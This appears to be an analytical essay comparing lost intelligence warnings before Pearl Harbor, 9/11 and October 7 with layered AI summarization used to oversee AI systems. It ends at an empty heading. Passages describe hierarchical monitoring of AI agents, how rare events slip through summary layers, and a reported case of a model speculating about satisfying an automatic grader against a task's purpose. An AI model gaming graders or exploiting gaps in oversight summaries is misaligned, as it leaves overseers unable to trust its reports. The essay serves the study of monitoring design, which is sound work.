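# Warnings lost in intelligence reporting before Pearl Harbor and 9/11, and what they suggest for AI oversight

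## Reporting tiers, AI summaries and the claim to be tested

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and before al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington in 2001, parts of the United States government held reports that later looked like warnings. A common reading of both disasters is that junior offices discarded the warnings or held them back because only someone at the top knew enough to understand them.

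That reading is now also relevant to AI oversight. Organizations that build and test AI have far more material than their staff can read, and some have AI models summarize it in layers, with a person reading the last layer. If warnings were lost on the way up a human hierarchy because the people below lacked context, the same could happen in a hierarchy of AI models. Whether the history supports that inference depends on what happened to particular documents, which the official inquiries recorded in unusual detail.

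### The two attacks and their inquiries

On December 7, 1941, Japanese naval aircraft struck American forces in Hawaii and put 18 warships and more than 160 aircraft out of action in a little over two hours. *Doing It Until We Got It Right* (2023), a short history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, lists eight investigations. The Roberts Commission began eleven days after the attack. The Hart Inquiry, the Army Pearl Harbor Board, the Naval Court of Inquiry and the Clarke, Clausen and Hewitt investigations followed in 1944 and 1945. The last, the Joint Congressional Committee, opened on November 15, 1945 and published its findings in 40 volumes in 1946. The investigations reached conflicting verdicts. The Roberts Commission cleared the leadership in Washington, while the Naval Court cleared the admiral in Hawaii and blamed his superior in Washington. The Joint Committee matters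 most for tracing documents because it had all the relevant classified papers, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. The Roberts Commission had not examined who received those messages.

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. *The 9-11 Commission Report* (2004) covered the whole government's preparedness and immediate response. The Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reviewed only how the FBI had handled intelligence before the attacks. That narrower scope is useful here because it let investigators trace individual memos from person to person.

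### From raw report to briefing

*How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's official guide to its 18 organizations, divides intelligence work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Military writers formalized this cycle only after the Second World War. Critics have long objected that the real work is less orderly, but the cycle still shows where a document can stop.

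Suppose a customs officer at a small port writes a memo about a buyer who has ordered an odd quantity of fertilizer. The memo is a raw report, meaning an intercept, memo or document as first written, before anyone has summarized it. Whether the officer writes it depends partly on the planning step, in which senior officials set priorities. Collectors receive these priorities as requirements, which are instructions about what information to look for and pass on. If no requirement mentions fertilizer, the memo may never leave the port.

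If it does leave, it joins a pile. Some items need decoding or translation before anyone can judge them, and there is usually too much to read, so somebody triages the material by urgency. An analyst then asks how reliable the source is and what other reports bear on the same matter. The analyst may also write an estimate, which is a judgment of what a set of reports means together. A chain can deliver many reports without an estimate, and its readers then have to work out for themselves what the reports mean together.

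Disseminating intelligence means sending it to the people who may need it, but each added recipient increases the risk of exposing a source. In 2001 the President's Daily Brief consisted of six to eight fairly short articles on subjects that CIA staff picked each day. A second brief went to a wider circle of officials and usually contained less, to protect sources and methods. So an item could lose detail for reasons unrelated to how important anyone thought it was. By this stage the customs memo, if it has survived, is perhaps half a sentence about unusual purchases at two ports.

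A tier is a level that receives material from below and decides what to pass on. People at a tier can judge an item only by its local relevance, which is how important it looks given what they know and are responsible for. The country needs them to select items by decision relevance, which is whether knowing the item would change what the final reader ought to do. The fertilizer order has little local relevance at the port, but its decision relevance is high if a minister has just learned that a group in that region is trying to build a truck bomb. On the common reading, the warnings of 1941 and 2001 also had high decision relevance but little local relevance.

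Requests also travel down the reporting chain. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that finished intelligence can lead its readers to ask for more, which starts the cycle again. A minister who asks about fertilizer can get the memo months after the port filed it. An item may therefore be lost because people below did not send it up or because people above did not ask for it.

"The top" is also ambiguous. The ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a guide from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, lists the customers for intelligence named in law: the president, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress. A report can reach one of them and miss another, so the claim that a warning "never reached the top" is vague unless the writer specifies which reader should have received the warning and what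 that reader could have done.

Two more terms come from the study of Pearl Harbor, where Roberta Wohlstetter made them standard in a 1962 book. A signal is a report or clue that points to a particular coming event. Noise is the reports that are irrelevant to that event, or misleading about it, and that compete with signals for attention. People sorting the reports don't know in advance which are signals and which are noise.

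### AI summaries in layers

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Transect* why someone might build such a chain out of AI models. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems. They examined one run in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) tried to produce a machine-learning research paper. The agent delegated work to helper agents 79 times. Together they generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and the helpers produced 89% of them. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need some 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks, to read it all. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts.

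Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that are too long or too specialized for people to evaluate directly. One family of approaches is recursive oversight, in which AI systems check parts of the work and report upward in layers until a person can handle what remains. In the simplest version, a summarization hierarchy, models summarize documents and then summarize the summaries until one short text is left.

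The number of summary layers in such a tree depends on how many documents there are and how many items go into each summary. With 10,000 documents and ten items per summary, the tree has four layers.

| Layer | Items going in | Summaries coming out | Documents behind each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 |

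In general, *N* documents at *b* items per summary need the smallest number of layers *k* for which *b*^*k* is at least *N*. Here 10^4 = 10,000, so *k* is 4, and the models write 1,111 summaries in all. A fact in any one document reaches the final text only if the models select it at all four layers. If that text is 1,000 words long, it has a tenth of a word for each document, so the models must leave out almost everything, however good they are. Putting 100 items into each summary cuts the number of layers to two. Each fact then goes through fewer rewrites, but the models must choose from 100 items at each layer instead of ten.

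An early working example came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) set out to summarize whole novels with GPT-3. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the books they trained on averaged over 100,000 words. They cut each book into passages and had the model summarize each one. They then joined the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time at the first join, and had the model summarize the joined text, repeating this until one summary covered the book. They aimed to shorten the text five- to tenfold at each step. They also gave the model its earlier summaries from the same level as context. The people who trained and rated the model could work quickly because they could judge one step without reading the whole book.

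The drawback was that, during training, raters judged each summary only against its direct input. A summary near the top could therefore get the highest rating even if its input had already lost the important detail. Wu and colleagues recognized this problem and gave the example of a mystery novel, in which a detail from an early chapter matters only later, and the summarizer of that chapter has not read the rest of the book. This closely resembles the common reading of Pearl Harbor and 9/11. The example makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because a mystery novelist plants the clue on purpose, whereas a file of raw reports may not contain one.

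The layered structure once used to summarize novels is now used to oversee AI systems. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes how the AI company Anthropic watched for abuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. A model then takes hundreds of these summaries as one input, typically all from the same customer, writes a report on the overall pattern and assigns a level of harm. Staff use that rating for triage and read the worst cases themselves.

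The second layer exists because some abuse is invisible in the first. One request to click a button on a website could be ordinary software testing, but a great many from one account may indicate a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. As in the common reading, the upper tier supplies context that the lower one lacks, but it can do so only if the first summaries mention the clicking. The designers' written list of possible harms works much like a requirement. They also told the model to flag plainly harmful conduct not on the list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

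In May 2026 Anthropic described a larger use of AI summaries in the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.8. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, had an older model, Opus 4.7, summarize them recursively, and had every summary rated for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts and found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the new model had speculated about how to satisfy an automatic grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

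That is a good result for a layered review, since one episode in a thousand is rare. But in a sample of that size, it still means hundreds of episodes, each giving the pattern a chance to reach a reader, while a one-off event gets only one. The same review found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising action beyond efforts to solve the task at hand. How reassuring that is depends on whether the summaries would have kept such a case if it had occurred only once. Researchers can measure this by planting known facts in the source material and counting how many remain in the summaries.

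Layered AI summaries have one advantage over the paper files of 1941. The originals are usually stored on the same system as the summaries, so a designer can add source links, which let a reader check a statement in a summary against the passage it rests on. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reading scientific papers in which the model summarizes the summaries of lower sections and gives each key point a reference that the reader can open. Sumers and colleagues had their model cite representative interactions for the same reason. Source links don't help with a document that left no trace in the summary, because nothing prompts the reader to look for it.

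### Three conditions

The common reading packs several factual claims into one sentence. Taken apart, it requires all of the following to be true of a given item:

1. The item existed at a lower tier before the attack, in a form that someone could have passed on.
2. Someone or something stopped it, or altered it, before it reached the top.
3. The top held knowledge at the time that would have shown the item's importance.

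An intercept that nobody had decoded or translated by the morning of the attack does not count as an existing warning, at least not a readable one. It was lost in collection or processing, without anyone judging its importance. The evidence on whether a warning was stopped or altered is in distribution lists, dates and successive drafts, so the inquiries that traced those records are more useful here than the ones that mainly assigned blame. A warning that arrived intact but led to no action counts against the common reading, however badly the officials who received it performed.

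The requirement about knowledge at the top is the hardest to establish, and it is also the easiest to assume because everyone knows after an attack what the item meant. Listing only what a particular official knew the week before takes some effort. The missing context may also have been in a neighboring office or another agency at the same level. In that case, sending the item upward would have helped only if someone there also had the context.

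A case from 1941 or 2001 supports the common reading only if it meets all three conditions, and how it fails matters to anyone designing an AI hierarchy. If the item reached the top and nobody acted, better summaries would have changed nothing. If a neighbor held the context, the useful fix is a sideways connection. If nobody held the context, the reporting chain could at most have kept the item where someone with a later question might find it.

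## Telling signals from noise: Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the best-known study of Pearl Harbor, concluded that no person or agency ever held all the signals at one time. The people who held many of them had too much else to read and expected the attack to come somewhere else. The common reading assumes instead that somebody at the top had the context needed to understand a warning.

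Wohlstetter was a researcher at RAND, an American policy research institute, and worked largely from the published record of the congressional inquiry. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), the Pentagon at first classified the manuscript, and for a while she was not allowed to read her own research. The book won the Bancroft Prize for history in 1963. Donald Rumsfeld, who was defense secretary on September 11, reportedly made his staff read it.

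### How a signal gets lost

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) starts from the fact that American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. She wrote that the United States had never had so complete a picture of an enemy, so a shortage of material could not explain the surprise. She blamed the amount of irrelevant material surrounding the relevant signals.

In Washington, signals about Japan competed with many reports about the war in Europe. Even within the Pacific traffic, Hawaii did not stand out. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, wrote in a 1982 review for The New York Review of Books that between August 1 and December 6, 1941, the United States deciphered 59 Japanese ship-movement messages about the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and 20 about Pearl Harbor.

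Most reports also had several plausible meanings. Wohlstetter wrote that before the event, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings." A government that asks its spies which ships are in a harbor may intend to bomb them, or it may want to know when the fleet sails so that its own ships can avoid it. People tended to choose the reading that fitted what they already expected of Japan. None of the last-minute estimates of Japanese targets included Pearl Harbor. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, called the problem "a poverty of expectations."

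Earlier false alarms had dulled attention too. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, lists the alerts of June 17, July 25 and October 16, 1941, which Wohlstetter examined for their effect on reactions in December. No attack on American forces followed any of them. She also described organizational obstacles. Naval war planners and naval intelligence were rivals. To protect secrecy, only a few officials saw the decoded messages. They saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others interpreted them the same way.

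All of this is hard to see afterward, because an investigator knows which reports mattered and can pick them out of the file. A list of the ten best clues to Pearl Harbor looks damning, but officials in 1941 had no such list. The same files would also have produced a list of clues to an attack on Manila, and it would probably have been longer.

In Wohlstetter's account, a warning can be lost at any level, including the top. Senior officials have more context than a clerk, but they also receive reports from more theaters, and their expectations shape what their subordinates look for.

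### The arithmetic of rare signals

Wohlstetter argued from documents, but simple arithmetic also shows how hard it is to find signals among noise, even for an office that does its job very well. Suppose 100,000 reports come in and 10 of them are signals. A filter, human or machine, catches 99% of the signals and wrongly flags 1% of the other reports. On average, it flags 9.9 signals and 999.9 of the other 99,990 reports, or about 1,010 in all. Each flagged report therefore has about a 1% chance of being a signal.

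Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence, gives the same result. It multiplies a hypothesis's initial odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A flag from this filter is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. But the odds that a random report is a signal start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to 1 to 101.

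An office can reduce the pile by making the filter stricter. To see what that costs, suppose the filter gives every report a score, that the scores of signals and of noise follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the curves lie just far enough apart to produce the 99% and 1% figures at one cutoff. Moving the cutoff gives these averages:

| Share of noise flagged | Signals caught, of 10 | Reports flagged | Flagged reports per signal caught |
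|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 10,009 | 1,001 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1,010 | 102 |
| 0.1% | 9.4 | 109 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 8.2 | 18 | 2 |

Tightening the cutoff from 1% to 0.1% spares the staff 900 reports but loses half a signal. Tightening it further to 0.01% spares them only 91 more reports and loses more than one additional signal. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed signal does compared with the value of an hour of reading time, which can't be determined from the filter's properties.

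Real filters for ambiguous reports are surely much worse than this one. If a filter catches 70% of signals and flags 5% of the noise, the staff get 7 signals among about 5,007 flagged reports, or about one in 715.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a filter, since one that discarded every report would judge 99.99% of them correctly. Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

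The table also leaves out how a false alarm affects the next warning. Betts reports that Israel's military command considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and complained afterward that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade them. Such records are also hard to interpret because, as Betts notes, citing the historian Avi Shlaim, a correct warning looks like a false alarm if it leads the defender to prepare and the attacker then calls off the attack.

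### Radio silence and the warning of December 2

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) weighed probabilities and consequences to analyze when to warn of an attack. They considered the position of an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division from November 27, 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and asked when that analyst should have raised an alert. The main evidence was that American stations picked up no radio signals after November 26 that they could attribute to the Japanese carriers.

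The calculation begins with where the carriers might be going. A July 1941 Army analysis had listed five places Japan might try to occupy, not including Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, as a sixth possible target because some reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably." They estimated what officials initially believed from contemporary documents, then updated those estimates for two events of late November, a diplomatic breakdown and a report that Japan was forming two task forces. The chance that the carriers' target was Manila Bay rose from 55.3% to 85.5%, and the chance that it was Oahu rose from 6.2% to 9.5%.

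They divided the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance a fleet covers in a day at 27 knots, and moved the carriers from triangle to triangle in half-day steps. The starting point was the Japanese port of Sasebo, because American naval intelligence believed the carriers were there. Each half-day without a radio signal then changed the probabilities according to how likely silence was in each place:

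| Where the carriers might be | Chance of radio silence in a half-day |
|---|---|
| Japanese home waters | 0.8 |
| Open ocean, out of range of any target | 0.8 |
| Near a target, including Oahu and the Philippines | 0.5 |
| Near China or the Japanese-held Mandate Islands | 0.2 |

These figures apply if at least one of two American listening stations was working. Blum and Paté-Cornell rated the stations 70% and 90% reliable, so there was a 3% chance that neither was working.

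The top two rows have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so an analyst could not tell from silence alone whether the carriers were in port or in the middle of the ocean. The Office of Naval Intelligence nevertheless concluded on December 1 that they were still in home waters. The phrase "no indications of any movement" in intelligence summaries from the Pacific probably encouraged that mistake, because a reader could easily take it to mean that the fleet was not moving.

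Each half-day of silence did lower the odds that a fleet was already close to the Philippines, by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A fleet sailing straight for Manila would have been close within days, so continued silence made both a delayed attack on Manila and a direct voyage to Oahu more likely.

Even so, the probability for Oahu stayed low. On December 5 the model put the chance of an attack there within four days at 0.5%, and on December 6 it put the chance within a week at 2.5%. Yet an alert for Oahu was the best choice under the model on December 2, when the probability was still too small to show on the graph. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unwarned strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, and assumed that the fleet needed two days' notice. With those losses, an alert is worth raising in a simple one-time choice once the chance of attack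 passes one in 100,000. The model's rule is more complicated because the analyst can also wait, and officials gained by delaying a war for which they were still preparing.

So the date of the alert depends heavily on numbers that nobody wrote down in 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that they based the costs and lead times only on their own sense of history. If an alert had cost a hundredth of the loss, the simple rule would have required a 1% chance of attack, and the four-day figure for December 5 would have been too low.

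They also assumed that war was certain to come eventually, so an alert could be early but never false. They gave each type of alert a fixed penalty that did not rise after earlier alarms, so Elazar's problem does not arise in their model. A real admiral who sent the fleet to sea whenever the risk passed one in 100,000 would soon have struggled to get anyone to take alerts seriously.

The model is more useful for separating bias from an honest but mistaken starting belief in Wohlstetter's account of expectations. On Blum and Paté-Cornell's numbers, officials should have been about 95% sure by late November that the carriers would attack American forces, at Manila or Oahu, yet naval analysts showed bias by continuing to name Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. With that mistaken starting belief, even an unbiased analyst who made every calculation correctly would have thought Manila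 about nine times more likely than Oahu, and ten days of silence would not have reversed that. Better reasoning might have justified a precaution at Pearl Harbor, but it would not have led analysts to predict the attack there.

### Whether there was a signal to find

Kahn thought the opposite of Wohlstetter, that the failure was "one not of analysis, but of collection." In his review he granted that false signals obscured the picture and that many intercepts pointed to a coming war, but he insisted that no intercept or other report ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese officials carried the orders by hand, and the ships of the strike force communicated by flag and signal lamp. The United States could have predicted the raid only if it had spent the previous years placing spies in Japanese government offices, photographing the fleet from the air and listening to it from ships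 near Japan.

If Kahn is right, the number of signals in the arithmetic above is zero. The filter would still flag 1,000 of the 100,000 reports, all of them noise, and no cutoff would help.

Wohlstetter had already conceded much of the factual point, writing that officials did not know the hour of the attack and lacked a complete list of targets. A report can also be a signal without naming the target, provided that it is more probable if an attack there is coming than if one is not. Four independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have raised Blum and Paté-Cornell's probability for Oahu from 9.5% to 63%. But this argument depends on the quality of the clues. For example, 20 ship-movement messages about Pearl Harbor do not favor it over the Philippines if 59 concerned the Philippines.

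Wohlstetter's better reply is that expectations also guide what intelligence gets collected. Kahn himself faulted the commanders in Hawaii for not flying long-range reconnaissance, but the planes that might have seen the carriers stayed on the ground partly because nobody expected carriers. More collection would also have produced more reports to sort, a problem Kahn's remedies don't address.

How far Kahn and Wohlstetter disagree depends on the decision in question. Kahn seems right that the files lacked the material to predict a Sunday morning raid on a particular harbor, but putting the fleet on higher alert required much less evidence. Wohlstetter concluded that planners had to accept uncertainty and make plans that would work without a clear warning, which suggests that she did not think the files held enough to predict the attack either.

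Kirkpatrick found Wohlstetter too gloomy and wrote that postwar reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. Betts disagreed in 1978, five years after the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. He argued that reorganizing agencies cannot prevent such failures because the evidence is ambiguous, people's judgments are ambivalent and reforms weaken over time. He thought the worst failures came mainly from leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates.

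Betts also thought that the usual remedies create problems of their own. His notes describe how a Senate committee criticized officials for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, which had contributed to an intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974. The failure of October 1973 was largely the reverse, because people disregarded warning indicators after finished analysis had played down the chance of war. This matters for anyone designing layers of summaries, since a rule to trust the summary would have helped with Cyprus but hurt in October 1973.

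In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl rejects the idea that warnings usually get lost in noise. He argues that stopping an attack requires precise tactical warning and a decision maker willing to act on it. A commander who knows only that war is likely doesn't know what to do on a given morning. According to the review from Air University Press, Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Intelligence officers had information to present in both cases, but Admiral Chester Nimitz was receptive to it before Midway. In the terrorism cases, Dahl puts more weight on the lack of specific intelligence.

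Specific warning may still not be enough. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that American intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defense officials largely failed to recognize it because they were pursuing other policies. This supports Betts and means the second half of Dahl's requirement matters a good deal.

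### The warnings before October 7, 2023

The attack on Israel of October 7, 2023 allows a test of Wohlstetter's argument on evidence she never saw. Hamas and allied militants crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israeli military published its main internal inquiries in February 2025, but they have the obvious weakness that the military was investigating itself. On the third anniversary of the attack, Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that the country was still waiting for a state commission.

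The most important document was "Jericho Wall," the Israeli name for a Hamas plan to overrun the Israeli division around Gaza. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found a conceptual version in 2018, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of it that year. Military Intelligence obtained a detailed operational version in May 2022. Collection had therefore succeeded in a way it never did in 1941, although the plan didn't include the date of the attack.

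Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a framework for building up Hamas's forces, not something Hamas was about to carry out. According to testimony before a review panel led by the retired general Roni Numa, only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could execute it. One of them, a sergeant known as "V," emailed the Gaza division's intelligence director and other senior intelligence officers to say that Hamas had practiced the plan and meant to use it. IDA, an American defense research institute, published the email.

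Contrary to the common reading, the people at the bottom saw the importance of the material and sent it up, and more senior people with a wider view discounted it. Their wider view was part of the problem. They believed that the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas and, according to FDD's (2025) summary of the inquiry, that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist who did not want a major escalation. Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, notes that Gaza ranked as a secondary threat behind Hezbollah and Iran, much as the Pacific had competed with Europe in 1941. The General Staff worried mainly about Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets, and most intelligence work on Gaza focused on them.

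Some of the information was lost on its way up the chain of command. Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, said he first heard of Jericho Wall after the attack, although he had earlier headed both Military Intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza. One of the roughly 60 pages in a Southern Command document from November 2022 covered the possibility of a large above-ground assault, which the document called a "raid." The command's worst case involved several dozen attackers, but about 5,000 came.

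Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the war did not know that its core dated from 2018, although this information was in an old file. People familiar with the panel's discussions told Ynet that commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years.

Still, the plan was hardly lost in noise, since it had a name and the military's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that in July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered war preparations based on the plan, and that nobody acted on the order. Finkelman had concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised the attack as a drill, or if Israel mistook its preparations for fear of an Israeli strike. At 3 a.m. on October 7, Finkelman,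 by then head of Southern Command, reportedly explained Hamas's heightened alert in those same two ways. This fits Wohlstetter's point about expectations better than her point about volume.

One of the inquiries concluded that nobody, "not even at the lowest intelligence level," had detected any sign of the attack in advance. That is hard to reconcile with V's email unless the sentence refers only to the time of the attack. The inquiries also counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack. That number means little without a count of similar signs that came to nothing, which people tend to leave out after an attack.

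In the weeks before the attack, the military tried a standard remedy by setting up "red teams," groups whose task is to challenge the prevailing view. It asked them to reexamine the belief that Hamas was deterred, and at the end of September 2023 they largely agreed that it was. Betts had listed devil's advocacy among the remedies that are either impractical or mixed blessings, and here it probably gave a mistaken belief some support.

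One of the signs can be compared with the year before. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Hamas operatives gradually activated 45 SIM cards between the evening of October 5 and two hours before the attack. At 3:03 a.m., Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, sent an alert that this and other signs could point to an offensive. But its agents discounted the cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the previous year, and nothing had happened. If the earlier activation was routine, the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the agents reasoned sensibly.

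It may not have been routine. Zitun reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, the same season, and postponed the attack to prepare its forces. None of the published accounts connects the earlier SIM cards to that plan, and Ynet gives somewhat different dates for the postponed attacks. But if the two were connected, the agents took a postponed attack as evidence that the cards were harmless.

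## Decrypts without an estimate: Washington and Hawaii in 1941

The Israeli officers who misjudged Jericho Wall had the plan itself. Similarly, senior officials in Washington in 1941 regularly read translations of Japan's secret diplomatic messages. But they read them a folder at a time, with no written judgment of what the messages meant together. The commanders in Hawaii saw only occasional paraphrases.

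Those commanders were Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose Army forces were responsible for protecting the fleet in harbor. Both lost their commands nine days after the attack. People have argued ever since about what Washington should have told them.

### How Magic reached its readers

Magic was the American code name for intelligence from Japan's coded diplomatic messages. Radio stations in the United States and the Philippines intercepted the messages and sent them to Washington, where the Army and the Navy pooled them and took alternate days decrypting and translating them. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* (1945), part of Admiral Kent Hewitt's inquiry report, describes how the Navy distributed the translations. Lieutenant Commander Alvin Kramer took them to the heads of naval intelligence, who sent them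 each day to the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark. The president and the State Department also received the material daily.

Colonel Rufus Bratton delivered decrypts for the Army. He told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that he sometimes stood by while a general read the folder, in case the general had questions (top secret report of 1944, reprinted by the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, 1946). This chance to ask questions was often the closest a reader came to getting an analyst's opinion.

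Magic covered only diplomatic messages. The Americans could not read Japan's naval codes, so they tracked its warships by traffic analysis, identifying and locating them from call signs and the direction of radio signals. The Navy's unit at Pearl Harbor worked on this naval traffic and decrypted no diplomatic messages. Its counterpart in the Philippines read some but sent none to Pearl Harbor.

Washington had good reason to restrict access to Magic. If Japan had learned that the Americans were reading its messages, it would have changed its codes, and the Americans would have lost the source until they broke the new ones. Sending the material to the field in an American code added to the risk. According to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the Joint Committee's report by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, the Army considered its own codes less secure than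 the Navy's and forwarded no Magic to field commanders. The Navy occasionally sent the Pacific Fleet a paraphrase.

The Joint Committee accepted the need for secrecy but thought officials had come to value the broken code above the information they got from it. General Hayes Kroner ran the intelligence branch of the Army's intelligence division, but his superiors never let him see Magic, even though his subordinate Bratton delivered it. Nobody showed the FBI, whose job was to catch spies, a February 1941 message listing the kinds of information Tokyo wanted its agents in the United States to collect.

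Restricting the decrypts to a list of readers hurt analysis more than delivery. Writing an estimate requires comparing new messages with older ones and with what the FBI or the fleet has noticed. The list consisted mainly of busy officials and left out most of the people who might have done that work. The rivalry that Wohlstetter described made the problem worse. Naval war planners did not keep the head of naval intelligence or the chief of its Far Eastern section properly informed of the warnings they were sending to the outposts, so the officers who knew the incoming intelligence best had a poor idea of what the outposts were being told.

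It also encouraged people to assume that someone else had passed information on. In February 1941 Kimmel asked Stark to settle who was responsible for keeping the fleet informed, and Stark answered that naval intelligence understood its duty. Stark and his chief war planner, Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, later testified that they "thought" Kimmel was receiving Magic. Neither man checked in more than six months. General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, believed the Navy would give such material to Short.

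### The ships in the harbor

On September 24, 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each, noting where possible when two or more shared a wharf. (The text in *Imminence of War*, a chapter of a history of the attack and the salvage of the fleet, has the date as September 21.) Writers later called this the "bomb plot" message, since a map of ships by area is what a bomber crew would want. Several related messages followed, and the time the Americans took to translate them varied a good deal:

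| Message | Sent | Translated | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo asks for ships by harbor area | September 24 | October 9 | 15 |
| Tokyo asks for reports twice a week, in great secrecy | November 15 | December 3 | 18 |
| Tokyo asks about ships in certain areas | November 18 | December 5 | 17 |
| Honolulu reports ships by area | November 18 | December 6 | 18 |
| Tokyo asks for reports even when no ship moves | November 29 | December 5 | 6 |
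| Tokyo asks for daily reports and about balloons and nets | December 2 | December 30 | 28 |
| Honolulu describes the harbor's weak defenses | December 6 | December 8 | 2 |

By comparison, Tokyo's November 22 message giving its ambassadors a final deadline for the negotiations was ready in English the same day. It was in "purple," the code used for the most important diplomatic traffic. The dates suggest that translators gave purple messages priority, which was sensible but had an unlucky result. Those messages revealed when the talks would end, but the details about Pearl Harbor were in the routine consular traffic.

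The first five translations were available in Washington before the attack. No one can establish exactly who read them, because officials did not initial what they had seen. This gap troubled the Joint Committee, but the committee could tell that the intelligence and war plans divisions of both services had the messages and raised no question about their meaning. No high-ranking officer attached to them the significance they later acquired. The request thus moved up the chain without trouble, but people near the top discounted it or, perhaps more accurately, never stopped to think about it.

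It is harder to say how much they should have made of it. In *The Real Essence of the Problem*, part of a review written in about 1957, the Army codebreaker William Friedman pointed out that Tokyo was also getting spy reports from the Philippines, Panama, Seattle and San Francisco. He thought Japan showed far more interest in Pearl Harbor than in the other bases, but that this might have been because it feared a first strike by the American fleet. Kahn counted nearly three times as many deciphered ship messages about the Philippines as about Pearl Harbor, which makes even the extra interest doubtful. But Tokyo's request for reports of ships by area did set Pearl Harbor apart.

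Suppose a navy planning to raid a harbor is three times as likely to make such a request as one merely watching a fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell's late-November probability for Oahu then rises from 9.5% to 24%. A commander on Oahu would want to know that, even though Manila remains the more likely target. An analyst would be wrong to treat all five translations as separate clues of equal strength, which would raise the figure to 96%. They came from one exchange between the same two offices, and most only adjusted the original request, so they add much less than that.

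The Joint Committee took a similar middle position. It found that nobody could fairly conclude that the messages were a bomb plot, but that they showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and should have gone to Hawaii with the other available intelligence. Japanese officers questioned after the war did not list the berthing plan among the information the attacking force used. *Imminence of War* gives the spies more credit and attributes the pilots' assigned targets to Japan's detailed knowledge of the harbor. Either way, the request could have been useful evidence of Japanese intentions even if it did little to help bomber crews.

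### What nobody had translated

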